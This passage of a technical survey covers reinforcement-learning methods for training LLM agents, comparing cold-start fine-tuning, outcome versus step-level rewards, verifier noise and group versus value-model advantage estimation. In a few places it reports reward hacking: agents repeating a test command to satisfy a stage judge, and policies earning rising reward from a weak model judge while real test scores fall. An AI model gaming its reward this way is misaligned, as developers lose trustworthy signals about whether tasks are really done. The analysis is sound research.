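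A model's score right after SFT can be a poor guide to how well it will do after RL. The original Qwen3-4B solved 47.4% of AIME 2025 problems without tools. After SFT on real rollouts, it solved only 29.8% with tools, but RL then raised this to 70.0%.

Another open choice is whether to keep failed rollouts. The SWE-Master pipeline discarded them. *Terminal-World* (2026) found that removing them from its terminal data hurt more than using a smaller dataset, at both 8 and 14 billion parameters. It attributes this to the failures covering harder tasks and containing more attempts to correct errors. Training the model to make failed rollouts less likely did even worse. *Tmax* (2026), another terminal recipe, also keeps failures. It generated 16,500 rollouts with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and removed only those with unparseable tool calls, so only about 8,000 of its examples are successes.

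This fits the earlier finding that RL mainly helps agents recover from errors, because a dataset of successful runs with few errors contains few recoveries for a model to imitate. But *Terminal-World* compared models trained on these datasets with SFT alone, and the failures in the data might matter less once the agent makes its own mistakes during RL.

*Terminal-World* also found that leaving step-by-step guidelines in the task instructions lowered performance substantially. A plausible reason is that the model learns to follow a supplied plan, which it doesn't have at test time.

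### When imitation limits exploration

A supervised cold start can teach an agent to stop searching early. Zeng and colleagues found that their teacher model, Qwen3-32B, averaged only 1.4 tool calls per question and almost never opened a web page. A student trained to imitate such rollouts starts RL with the same habit and may never try the deeper searches that would earn more reward.

They therefore changed the teacher's behaviour before collecting its rollouts. For each question, they drew a random plan of three to eight tool calls. The first call was always a search, and each later one was either another search or opening a page. Given only the plan, the teacher followed it 28% of the time. When they also started each of its thoughts with a cue, such as a suggestion to examine one of the results, it followed the plan 77% of the time and averaged 4.4 tool calls. They kept only rollouts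 with correct answers and had another model rewrite the cues in natural language.

Zeng and colleagues then ran the same RL from the original model, an ordinary cold start and this more exploratory one. Early in training, the exploratory version earned less reward than the ordinary one. Later it overtook both alternatives while the ordinary version levelled off, so a short experiment would have led to the wrong choice of cold start.

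The effect of the cues varies more across benchmarks than the training curves suggest. When Zeng and colleagues removed the cues from data generation, the final score fell from 0.474 to 0.411 on WebWalkerQA, a test of navigating websites, but rose from 0.475 to 0.511 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Extra searching presumably helps less when the answer depends on reasoning. An ordinary cold start may therefore narrow exploration on one task and be adequate on another. Where it does narrow exploration, changing the examples can fix the problem without removing SFT.

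### Preparation before the cold start

Earlier training also affects how well a model does in RL. In the Composer 2 experiment above, lower loss when predicting code from Cursor's own codebase, measured after continued pretraining and SFT, went with higher RL reward. Cursor also used this loss, along with tests of coding knowledge and of tracking a program's state, to choose Kimi K2.5 as its starting model.

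Such a predictor could save a lot of money, since measuring loss is much cheaper than a full RL run. The evidence supports it only for versions of one model given different amounts of the same training. It doesn't show that loss can rank models from different families, or that a lower loss would still help after a longer RL run. A model might also get better at predicting code without getting better at using a terminal.

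*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) tests the effect of pretraining data more directly. Its developers pretrained models with and without agent data, gave both the same cold start, and then ran RL. The model with agent data trained more stably and reached higher performance. In a related experiment, a version trained on difficult reasoning problems but no tool use fell well behind a Qwen base model on most agent benchmarks after the same cold start. Adding tool-use data to pretraining closed much of that gap. A cold start therefore doesn't fully make up for a lack of agent data in pretraining.

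### How much SFT, and from which teacher

Published cold starts vary widely in size. The ALFWorld agent was trained on about 500 rollouts, while Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA fine-tuned their midtrained models on about 430,000, most of them generated by GLM-5.2. Teachers range from the model itself to systems many times larger. Since these projects also differ in their tasks and starting models, we can't tell from their results which amount of data or which teacher is best.

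*SWE-AGILE* (2026) balanced the amount of supervised data against how closely it matched the RL setup. It first trained its coding agent on 2,200 existing rollouts, to which a larger Qwen model had later added reasoning, and 200 new ones collected in the exact harness used for RL. The new rollouts were meant to reduce the change in conditions between supervised training and RL.

*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) varied the amount of SFT while keeping the RL settings fixed. It compared three input formats, which gave the model the current state of the task, the history of states and actions, or only past actions. With 21% of the full SFT run, reward stayed at zero throughout RL. With 43%, reward began to rise for the first two formats but stayed at zero for the actions-only format. Even after the full SFT run, the actions-only model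 never reached the reward that the current-state model achieved with 43%, so the amount of SFT a model needs depends partly on how its harness presents the task.

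## Whether to reward only the final result or also the steps

Every laboratory in the earlier comparison rewards checkable outcomes wherever it can. Most researchers accept this, but they disagree about whether an agent learns better when individual steps also earn credit. In experiments on household tasks and puzzles, researchers report large gains from step-level credit. On web search, tool use and formal proof, the gains are mostly a point or two, and scores sometimes fall.

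### Why outcomes became the default

Many software repositories already have a test suite, and running it takes far less compute than generating a rollout. The result is also hard to dispute, because passing the tests is close to what the developer wants. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, credit DeepSeek-R1 with making this approach popular. It produced strong reasoning with less risk of reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task) than a learned reward model.

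Rewarding steps requires deciding which steps are good, and often even an expert can't tell. If an agent fixing a bug opens a file that turns out to be irrelevant, it may have wasted a turn, or it may have ruled out a possible cause.

### One score for a hundred turns

The weakness of an outcome reward grows with the length of the task. An agent might spend 100 turns on the leap-year bug. At turn 4 it installs an old version of a library that the tests depend on, and from then on no patch can pass. At turn 70 it writes a correct fix, but the rollout still fails. If two of the other seven attempts succeed, GRPO gives every token the agent wrote in this rollout an advantage of −0.58, which discourages the correct fix as much as the bad installation.

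Averaging over many rollouts eventually separates the effect of turn 4 from that of the 99 turns that made no difference, but slowly. If each turn contributes an independent gradient of similar size, the gradients from those 99 turns average out to zero but add noise. Measuring the effect of turn 4 then takes roughly 100 times as many rollouts as it would if the advantage applied to that turn alone.

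Step-level credit reduces this noise, but it may be wrong in a consistent direction, which more rollouts won't correct. PPO's value model is one source of finer-grained credit, and researchers have proposed several others that need no value model.

### Learned scores for each step

A process reward model is a network trained to score individual steps. Its training labels come from people, or from software that resumes the task from each step many times and records how often the attempts succeed. The second method takes a lot of compute for an agent, because running eight continuations from each of 100 turns adds 800 partial rollouts, each in its own copy of the environment.

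A fixed scorer can also become unreliable as the policy changes and produces steps unlike those the scorer was trained on. *RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested several learned scorers on ALFWorld, the text-based household tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Plain GRPO solved 50.0% of tasks, and GRPO with the best scorer solved 48.4%. GRPO's results varied by about 3 points between training runs, so this gap is too small to show that the scorer did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

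### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) gets step-level credit from the outcomes alone. It looks for states that several rollouts of one task have in common, such as standing in front of the same closed fridge, and compares what the agent did next. The advantage of step $t$ in rollout $i$ becomes

$$A_{i,t}=A_i+\omega A^{\text{step}}_{i,t}$$

where $A_i$ is the usual GRPO advantage and $\omega$ is a weight, commonly 1. To get the second term, the software gives each action a return of $\gamma^{n}$ if its rollout succeeded $n$ steps later and 0 if it failed, then subtracts the mean return of all actions taken from that state and usually divides by the standard deviation.

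Suppose three rollouts reach the fridge, with $\gamma=0.95$. One succeeds 5 steps later, one succeeds 20 steps later, and one fails. Their returns are 0.77, 0.36 and 0, which give step advantages of +1.25, −0.06 and −1.19. The quick success gets most of the credit and the slow one almost none. If only one rollout visits a state, its step advantage there is zero.

The third agent may have correctly opened the fridge and made its mistake ten steps later. GiGPO would still discourage opening the fridge. Feng and colleagues designed RewardFlow to avoid this. It joins all the rollouts of a task into one graph, with states as points and actions as arrows between them, and works backwards from the successful endings. A state that is $d$ steps from success along the shortest observed path gets a value of $\gamma^d$, and the reward for an action is the change in value it produces. With $\gamma=0.9$,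 an action that moves the agent from four steps away to three gets $0.9^3-0.9^4$, or about +0.07, even if its own rollout later failed. The rewards for walking in a circle add up to zero, because the agent ends at the value it started from.

The table shows success rates from Feng and colleagues, averaged over three training runs. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle shown to the models as images.

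| Task | Model size | GRPO | GiGPO | RewardFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.5B | 49.5% | 50.8% | 62.8% |
| ALFWorld | 3B | 49.2% | 64.6% | 75.5% |
| ALFWorld | 7B | 70.6% | 80.7% | 84.6% |
| WebShop | 1.5B | 45.1% | 60.7% | 66.4% |
| WebShop | 3B | 49.0% | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| WebShop | 7B | 65.1% | 70.6% | 74.7% |
| Sokoban | 3B | 22.9% | 19.8% | 49.5% |
| Sokoban | 7B | 26.0% | 37.8% | 67.4% |

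These are large gains, and building the graph added only about two seconds to each training step. However, in a separate test on ALFWorld with the 3B model, nearly half of RewardFlow's lead over GiGPO came from data preparation. GiGPO rose from 75.2% to 78.6% when it used RewardFlow's way of recognising states and discarding invalid actions, while RewardFlow reached 82.8%.

Another test shows that step rewards can't replace outcome rewards. The 3B model solved 75.5% of ALFWorld tasks with both kinds of credit, 59.4% with outcome credit alone, and 7.0% with step credit alone. Neither method helps when every rollout in a group fails, because both get their information from the successes.

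ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban also suit these methods unusually well, because an agent often returns to the same room, page or board. Two search agents rarely read the same text, so Feng and colleagues grouped search states by similarity of meaning. On search questions, RewardFlow led GiGPO by about 2 points at both 3B and 7B. Coding is harder still, because two rollouts rarely leave a repository in the same condition after several edits.

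### Information gain

A search agent's training questions have known answers, which offers another way to score a turn. After each search, the software measures how probable the policy finds the correct answer. The information gain of turn $t$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_t=\pi_\theta(a\mid q,\tau_{\le t})-\pi_\theta(a\mid q,\tau_{\le t-1})$$

where $a$ is the reference answer, $q$ the question and $\tau_{\le t}$ the rollout up to turn $t$. The probability is a geometric average over the tokens of the answer, so long answers don't suffer for their length. If a search raises it from 0.05 to 0.40, the turn earns 0.35. If the next search repeats the first and raises it to 0.41, that turn earns 0.01. The calculation takes one extra pass through the model per turn and works even when the whole group fails.

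An earlier method, IGPO, normalises these gains across all turns together. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A²TGPO* that the first search usually gains the most because the agent starts with no evidence, so normalising all turns together undervalues later ones. They compare each turn only with turns at the same position in other rollouts. They also keep credit on a similar scale throughout a rollout and loosen the clipping limits for turns with high gains.

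On questions that need several searches, Qwen3-4B averaged 46.0% with GRPO, 44.9% with IGPO and 48.1% with A²TGPO. A²TGPO's lead over GRPO was 2.1 points with Qwen3-8B and 2.6 with Qwen2.5-7B. A²TGPO's change to clipping accounted for 1.35 points of the 2-point lead on Qwen3-4B, so better credit assignment alone added about 0.7. In the same experiments, GiGPO beat GRPO by only 0.2 to 0.8 points, far less than it did on ALFWorld.

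Measuring information gain also requires a single short answer. A bug may have dozens of acceptable fixes, and the probability of one particular patch is a poor measure of how close the agent is to any of them.

### Steps that a program can check exactly

Formal mathematics comes closest to an ideal test of process rewards. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A proof in Lean is a series of commands called tactics, and the software reports which tactics are valid. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) used these reports to train two 7-billion-parameter models that write a whole proof at once.

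Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and all later ones score −0.1. The training code subtracts the group's average success rate from each score and adds the result to the GRPO advantage only at each tactic's first token, which names the kind of step. Spreading the same credit over the whole tactic worked less well.

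The step scores added between 0 and 1.4 points over GRPO on outcomes alone, across two models, two benchmarks and two limits on attempts. With step scores, one model solved 57.1% of MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, within 32 attempts, compared with 55.7% with outcomes alone. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, the same model solved 19.0% within 64 attempts under both methods. Nearly all the comparisons favored the step scores, but the standard deviations were as high as 1 point, so many of the individual gains are uncertain.

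Lean can check each step of a proof exactly, but it can confirm only that the step is valid, and a valid step may not help complete the proof. Rewards for apparent progress have not clearly solved this problem. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tested three finer rewards for proofs. One based on the number of tactics gave slight gains. The other two, based on how powerful each tactic was and how many open goals it closed, did slightly worse than a plain reward for success or failure.

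*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to software and terminal work, where no proof checker can judge the whole task. The agent first writes a plan, and the training software divides the rollout into the plan's stages. Each stage has conditions that should be met by the time it ends. Code checks the conditions it can, and a language model judges the rest. A completed stage adds 0.2 to the reward in a failed rollout and 0.5 in a successful one, and an incomplete stage subtracts the same amount. With outcome rewards of −1 and 1, completing stages alone can't lift a failed rollout above a successful one.

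The team compared this scheme with outcome-only GRPO on Qwen3.5-9B. GRPO improved for 15 training steps, then fell back to roughly its starting score on SWE-bench Verified by step 20. The version with stage rewards improved over all 30 steps and reached 56.0%. The stage rewards may have kept training stable, but GRPO collapsed so early that it is a weak baseline, and better tuning might have closed much of the gap. The team's 27-billion-parameter model gained only 1.2 points on the same benchmark after full training, from 83.0% to 84.2%, and there was no outcome-only run of the same length for comparison.

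### When step-level credit did not help

Experiments by Zhu and colleagues are the strongest evidence against expecting much from these methods. The researchers had previously found that agents trained on outcome rewards recover well from errors but don't take better first steps, which hurts them when they have few turns. Accurate step rewards ought to fix this weakness.

FrozenLake, the grid game, allowed a proper test of the idea because its rules are fully known. A program can work backwards from the goal and calculate the exact value of every move. Training on those values made the agent much more reliable under tight turn limits, and GiGPO also helped the 4-billion-parameter model there. BFCL, the tool-use benchmark, has no such exact values. The table shows pass@8 on both, and it includes PPO because PPO's value model also gives credit within a rollout.

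| Task and model | Turns allowed | Before RL | GRPO | GiGPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 4B | 25% | 30.3% | 28.7% | 38.4% | 38.5% |
| FrozenLake, 4B | 100% | 61.6% | 72.4% | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| FrozenLake, 8B | 25% | 34.0% | 31.9% | 34.6% | 40.4% |
| FrozenLake, 8B | 100% | 58.5% | 78.0% | 71.5% | 85.0% |
| BFCL, 4B | 25% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| BFCL, 4B | 100% | 26.4% | 30.2% | 31.3% | 33.4% |
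| BFCL, 8B | 25% | 4.8% | 3.8% | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| BFCL, 8B | 100% | 37.8% | 45.0% | 43.5% | 48.0% |

With a quarter of the turns on BFCL, GiGPO and PPO barely improved on the untrained model. Zhu and colleagues describe both methods as similar to GRPO on this benchmark. That fits GiGPO's results but slightly understates PPO's, which were 1.7 to 3.2 points above GRPO's at every turn limit, though the scores have no error bars. With the full number of turns, GiGPO scored below GRPO on all four task sets at the 8B model size, trailing by 7.8 points on the programming problems.

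Ratings from a strong judge also did not provide consistently good supervision, especially on BFCL. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate each action from 0 to 10 before the environment executed it, given the history and the number of turns left. By contrast, GRPO with randomly varied turn limits raised the 4B model's BFCL score at the tightest limit from 2.5% to 8.5%, using only the outcome reward.

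These results are consistent with the large gains on ALFWorld. Step-level credit helps when it is accurate, and it is most often accurate in small environments where states recur or a program can calculate their value. It is still unclear whether it would help a laboratory's coding agent, because the controlled comparisons here only cover models with up to 9 billion parameters.

### Production systems are rarely outcome-only

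*How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL*, a guide to three commercial agents, lists outcome-based rewards among the methods they share. The outcome is the main part of each reward, but all three companies add other terms.

Moonshot trains Kimi K2.5 to split large tasks among sub-agents that work in parallel. According to *Kimi K2.5*, the reward for the main agent is

$$r=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

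where $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result. The first term rewards creating sub-agents. Moonshot added it to prevent what it calls serial collapse, in which the main agent settles into doing everything itself and never finds out whether delegating would help. But a reward for creating sub-agents invites the agent to create dozens of them with no sensible division of work. The second term therefore rewards sub-agents for finishing what they were assigned. Moonshot gradually reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so by the end of training only the result counts.

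It also limits the length of the longest parallel branch instead of the total number of steps. If three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 steps, including one by the main agent. Dividing the same 52 steps into 18, 17 and 17 reduces the count to 19. Under this limit, adding sub-agents helps only if it shortens the longest branch.

Moonshot updates only the main agent and keeps the sub-agents frozen, because a correct final answer doesn't show that every sub-agent did its job. Training fewer decisions avoids part of this credit problem. The finished system's search score was 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and it worked up to 4.5 times faster, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra rewards.

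Chroma (2026) trained Context-1, a 20-billion-parameter search agent that deletes retrieved documents to make room for more. Its reward includes credit for relevant documents found along the way. Without this credit, an agent that found the right page and then deleted it would earn the same reward as one that never found it. Cursor's extra reward terms for Composer 2, described earlier, are partly meant to curb habits that a test suite doesn't penalize, such as thinking at length in code comments.

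Each added reward term can create a new exploit. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, one condition for completing a stage was to make repeated attempts at a fix, but an agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times. Wang and colleagues responded with a penalty for repeated and empty commands. This term could only lower the reward, so agents had nothing to gain from exploiting it. The penalty almost eliminated repeated commands. Without it, the agent repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model, and its score on SWE-bench Verified after 30 steps was 49.4% instead of 56.0%.

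### Wrong rewards and model judges

Even an outcome reward is sometimes wrong. A test suite may miss a bug, or a string comparison may reject a correct formula written in a different form. Plesner and colleagues measured how much error training can tolerate, using MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 problems with deliberately corrupted test results, then evaluated it on 90 others with correct tests.

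In their main experiment, they flipped every test result for a whole group of attempts with probability $p$. A flip turns each reward $r$ into $1-r$, which reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. Before clipping, the expected advantage is therefore

$$(1-p)A+p(-A)=(1-2p)A$$

At 20% noise, 60% of the signal remains on average, and it still points in the right direction. The score late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean baseline of 0.890 at every noise level up to 20%. It fell by 1.4 points at 25% noise, by 2.0 points at 30%, and substantially at 40% and above. Each setting had three to six training runs, and the 95% interval at 20% noise ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss at that level could be more than 1 point.

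Other kinds of error did more damage. The next table shows the best validation score under each reward. The model scored 0.487 before training.

| Reward used in training | Training runs | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tests | 4 | 0.900 |
| 10% noise, whole group flipped together | 6 | 0.891 |
| 10% noise, one test flipped for every attempt | 2 | 0.893 |
| 10% noise, all tests of one attempt flipped | 2 | 0.864 |
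| 10% noise, single test results flipped | 2 | 0.854 |
| Judgments by a 30B model | 1 | 0.871 |
| Judgments by a 4B model | 1 | 0.704 |

GRPO learns by comparing the attempts in a group, and errors that affect single attempts change which one looks best. An overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a verifier will work. Plesner and colleagues also added no noise to the penalty for badly formatted answers, so the model could learn the format at any noise level. This may explain some of the model's tolerance to noise, just as Qwen2.5's gains from random rewards came largely from behavior it already had before this training.

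The experiment did not test consistent verifier errors, which are the most worrying kind. Its noise was random and changed each time the model attempted a problem, so the model could not learn to exploit it. Real verifiers tend to make the same mistake every time. If a test suite never runs one function, every patch that breaks that function still earns a reward of 1, and more rollouts only reinforce the behavior.

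Model judges are prone to this kind of error, and laboratories depend on them for work that no test can grade, such as the appearance of a web page. The 4B judge accepted over 90% of correct results but also many wrong ones. The rewards it gave kept rising during training, while the score on the real tests peaked early and fell to 0.652. Plesner and colleagues could see this divergence because MBPP has real tests, but with open-ended work, a developer would need a separate set of human grades to notice it.

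## Whether to compare attempts in a group or train a value model

PPO's value model can give each part of a rollout its own credit, while GRPO scores the whole rollout against other attempts at the same task. After DeepSeek-R1, most open projects chose group comparison. But since the summer of 2026, several teams have got better results on agent tasks with a value model. Zhipu, which trained GLM-5's agent skills with group averages, used a value model for GLM-5.2.

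### What the group average saves

*RC-GRPO* (2026) estimates that dropping the value model cuts memory use by about 50%, which matters most to small teams. Zhang and colleagues trained their 12-billion-parameter customer-service agent with GRPO on only four GPUs. Less can also go wrong without a value model, because an average of eight rewards needs no learning rate or warm-up and works as well at the start of training as it does later.

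The group average doesn't bias the direction of the policy update either. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average GRPO update, without the division by the standard deviation, equals $(1-1/G)$ times the true policy gradient. With eight rollouts, the average update has the right direction and seven eighths of the right size. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) objects that the group mean estimates the chance of success only from the start of the task, which makes GRPO increasingly biased over many turns. The objection is correct about the credit each turn receives, but a baseline that ignores the agent's later choices doesn't change the direction of the average update, so the problem is noise rather than bias.

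The leave-one-out baseline is similar, but it compares each attempt with the average of the others. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets 1 − 1/7, or 0.86, instead of the 1 − 2/8, or 0.75, it would get if the average included all eight. The leave-one-out value is always $G/(G-1)$ times the other, where $G$ is the group size, so with a fixed group size the methods differ only in the size of the update.

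### Why groups suit agents less well

The training software can't score a group until its slowest attempt finishes. If one attempt in ten takes an hour and the rest take ten minutes, a group of eight has a 57% chance of including at least one hour-long attempt. Asynchronous training keeps the hardware busy in the meantime, but the finished attempts grow stale as the policy changes.

Repeating each task also takes a lot of compute when attempts are long. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with terminal agents, generating rollouts took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time, excluding the machines that ran the containers. An update from 128 rollouts can cover 128 different tasks at one attempt each, or only eight tasks in groups of 16, and any group with identical outcomes provides no training signal. *Orchard* (2026) keeps groups but tries to waste fewer rollouts. It generates each task's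 rollouts in small batches, up to a limit, and assembles a more balanced training group from the results.

Comparing rollouts within a group also assumes that they faced similar conditions. If a search service fails during one rollout and works during the other seven, the affected rollout gets a negative advantage even if its decisions were just as good. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) compares the usual setup, in which faults can differ between rollouts, with one in which all the rollouts in a group share the same random faults.

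Some live tasks allow only one attempt. An assistant asked to cancel a user's order, for example, can't cancel it eight times. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) argues that learning from the single live attempt leaves too many alternatives unexplored, so it saves a snapshot of the task and runs further attempts offline in isolated copies. The user judges only the live attempt, so the others need another source of reward. This problem doesn't arise for Zhang and colleagues' agent, which trains with a simulated user and can restart any conversation.

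### Scoring a rollout on its own

With a value model, one rollout is enough. Let $V_t$ be the reward the value model predicts just before token $t$, and $R$ the final reward. One way to score the token is $R-V_t$, as in the earlier PPO example. Another is $V_{t+1}-V_t$, which asks whether the prediction rose after that token. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the usual method in PPO, mixes the two:

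$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=V_{t+1}-V_t$$

At the last token, $R$ takes the place of $V_{t+1}$. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the first score and $\lambda=0$ the second.

Suppose the leap-year agent opens the right file and the prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.6, but a later mistake makes the rollout fail. Opening the file gets a credit of +0.3 with $\lambda=0$ and −0.3 with $\lambda=1$. The lower setting gives fairer credit here, but only because the prediction was sensible. Relying on later predictions in this way, called bootstrapping, reduces noise but also lets the value model's errors affect the policy.

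A fixed $\lambda$ works badly for long rollouts. With $\lambda=0.99$, the real outcome has almost no weight in the score of a token written 1,000 tokens before the end. Recent methods therefore set $\lambda=1-1/(\alpha L)$, where $L$ is the length of the rollout. The real outcome then has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first token, however long the rollout is (0.14 for $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.51 for $\alpha=1.5$).

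The value model's bad reputation comes partly from poor implementation. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so a sound method should have reached nearly full reward. The standard PPO set-up improved and then collapsed. A different clipping rule fixed this at $\lambda=1$, but training became unstable again at $\lambda=0.99$. Every reward was either 0 or 1, but the value model was predicting rewards well outside that range. Restricting its output to between 0 and 1 stabilised training. They also stopped dividing advantages by their standard deviation across the batch, because this turns small errors into full-sized updates once the model solves nearly every problem.

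With these repairs, training on one response per problem matched or beat training on groups of 16 in the larger mathematics experiments. Both methods used the same policy objective and the same number of responses per update, so the comparison is reasonably well controlled. It didn't include any agent tasks.

### Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, July 2026) is the best-known challenge to comparing attempts in a group when training agents. It describes Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO), the method Zhipu used in training GLM-5.2. SAO runs each task once and trains on the rollout as soon as it finishes. It also uses a stricter clipping rule than PPO's, similar to the one in GLM-5. Most of the rest of the method is meant to make the value model reliable.

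Hou and colleagues pretrain the value model on a large dataset before RL begins. During RL they update it twice for every policy update, so its predictions keep up with the changing policy. They also freeze its attention layers, which had been producing unusually large gradients.

SAO skips the environment's text when it computes advantages. When the agent runs its tests, the log may fill 3,000 tokens before the agent writes again. SAO compares the value model's prediction at the last token of the test command with its prediction at the first token of the agent's next turn. If a passing test raises the prediction from 0.4 to 0.8, the command gets the credit, and SAO needs no predictions from inside the log. Hou and colleagues don't report results without this step. They did test using a single value for each turn, which scored 2.5 to 4.0 points lower on AIME 2025 after 400 updates than using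 a value for each token.

The main comparison used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters. For mathematics, the model was first fine-tuned to use Python. Each update used 128 rollouts, either one for each of 128 tasks or eight for each of 16 tasks. BeyondAIME, HMMT and IMOAnswerBench are further sets of competition problems.

| Training | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT Nov 2025 | IMOAnswerBench | SWE-bench Verified |
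|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 80.4% | 53.3% | 75.2% | 53.3% | 23.0% |
| Standard GRPO | 84.2% | 54.8% | 76.0% | 55.8% | – |
| GRPO, stricter clipping | 93.5% | 70.8% | 84.0% | 70.0% | 27.0% |
| One rollout, stricter clipping only | 94.2% | 71.5% | 86.7% | 71.3% | – |
| Full SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% | 88.3% | 74.0% | 29.8% |

Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates, and the table gives its last score before the collapse. SAO beat that score by 13.1 points on AIME 2025, but 9.3 of those points came from the clipping rule. Once GRPO had the same rule, switching to one rollout per task added only 0.7 points, and improvements to the value model added the other 3.1. On all four mathematics tests, the clipping rule accounts for at least 65% of the gap. These results support strict clipping in asynchronous training more than they support abandoning groups.

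SAO still beat GRPO with the same clipping rule on all five tests. The two scored about the same for roughly the first 400 updates, so an experiment that stopped there would have missed the difference. On SWE-bench Verified, the only software test, SAO led by 2.8 points, or 14 of 500 tasks.

Hou and colleagues averaged their AIME scores over 16 evaluation runs but report no repeated training runs. The ablations suggest that variation between training runs could matter. Without frozen attention, the AIME 2025 score fell to 90.6%, below the 94.2% of the version with only the clipping rule. The BeyondAIME score barely changed, from 74.8% to 74.5%. The parts of the method may interact in some complicated way, but a few unlucky runs could produce the same pattern. Updating the value model only once per policy update gave 95.0% on AIME 2025.

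Of the alternatives to groups and value models, a running average of past rewards needs the least compute. Hou and colleagues tried one that kept the last eight rewards for each problem, and the resulting model scored 79.8% on AIME 2025, slightly below its score before RL. Each visit to a problem produced only one rollout, so the eight rewards came from eight separate visits, and some came from a much older policy. In a simulated live writing task where the preferred style changed during training, a running average over the last 128 rewards also adapted more slowly than SAO. Hou and colleagues didn't include GRPO in that test, which allowed only one response per prompt.

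### A re-run without the pretrained value model

Outsiders can't repeat the whole SAO experiment, because Zhipu's pretrained value model and the process that made it aren't public. A team at the Chinese retailer JD.com rebuilt the rest for *Li²SAO*, starting the value model as a copy of the policy. The table compares GRPO, this reduced version of SAO, and the team's hybrid, which starts with groups of eight rollouts and later switches to single rollouts. The mathematics scores are averages over three years of AIME for a 4-billion-parameter model after 500 updates.

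| Task | GRPO | Reduced SAO | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in one response | 63.6% | 61.9% | 67.0% |
| Mathematics with Python | 61.8% | 63.2% | 64.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.6% | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 52.8% | 53.2% | 54.2% |

Single rollouts beat the group method wherever the model used tools, but by only four tasks on one software test and two on the other. Another group method, which computes one importance ratio per rollout, slightly beat the reduced version of SAO on both tests. The choice among group methods therefore mattered as much as the choice between groups and a value model.

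Both methods could have been set up better in this comparison. The value model had no pretraining, and its early predictions on tool-use tasks were much worse than guessing the average reward. The reduced version of SAO trailed GRPO by 6.0 points with Python after 100 updates and overtook it only later. GRPO had a looser clipping rule than the reduced SAO, although it didn't collapse in these experiments. The hybrid's results suggest that comparing attempts in a group is a good way to start while the value model learns, but JD's team designed the hybrid and had the most reason to tune it.

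JD's figures also show that the time saved can depend on how the GPUs are divided. With eight GPUs split evenly between training and generation, GRPO took 48.7 hours on the Python task and the reduced version of SAO took 35.5. When the team moved two of the training GPUs to generation, GRPO's time fell to 39.6 hours, which cut SAO's saving from 27% to 10%.

### Batch size can reverse the ranking

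Wei and colleagues, mostly at Scale AI, ran the most informative comparison. They gave PPO and GRPO the same policy objective, including the same strict clipping, and varied the number of rollouts in each update. For the agent experiments, they trained Qwen3.5-4B on command-line tasks for 200 updates. The scores below are averages across Terminal-Bench 2.1 and a related benchmark, TB-Lite. The model scored 18.0% before RL.

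| Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO clearly outperformed GRPO at 128 and 512 rollouts, but the lead disappeared at 2,048. PPO with 512 rollouts matched GRPO with 2,048.

Wei and colleagues explain this by how closely an update points along the true policy gradient. They approximate the expected cosine between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match, as

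$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where $B$ is the number of rollouts, $\nu$ measures the noise, and $c$ is the match that remains when the noise has averaged out. Say the group method has $c=1$ and $\nu=1{,}000$, while an imperfect value model has $c=0.9$ and $\nu=400$. At 128 rollouts the value model is ahead, 0.44 to 0.34. At 2,048 the two are level at 0.82. With 32,768 the group method leads, 0.99 to 0.89, because more rollouts remove noise but can't remove the value model's errors.

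Longer tasks are noisier, so GRPO should need larger updates to match PPO. In a simulated running task, GRPO's noise rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes grew from 5 actions to 200. On single-response mathematics, GRPO matched the same two versions of PPO with updates of 256 to 1,024 rollouts, while the terminal agents needed 2,048. Those agents averaged only 26 to 30 turns, so a coding agent that works for 100 turns might need even larger updates. This is an extrapolation, because mathematics and terminal work differ in much more than length.

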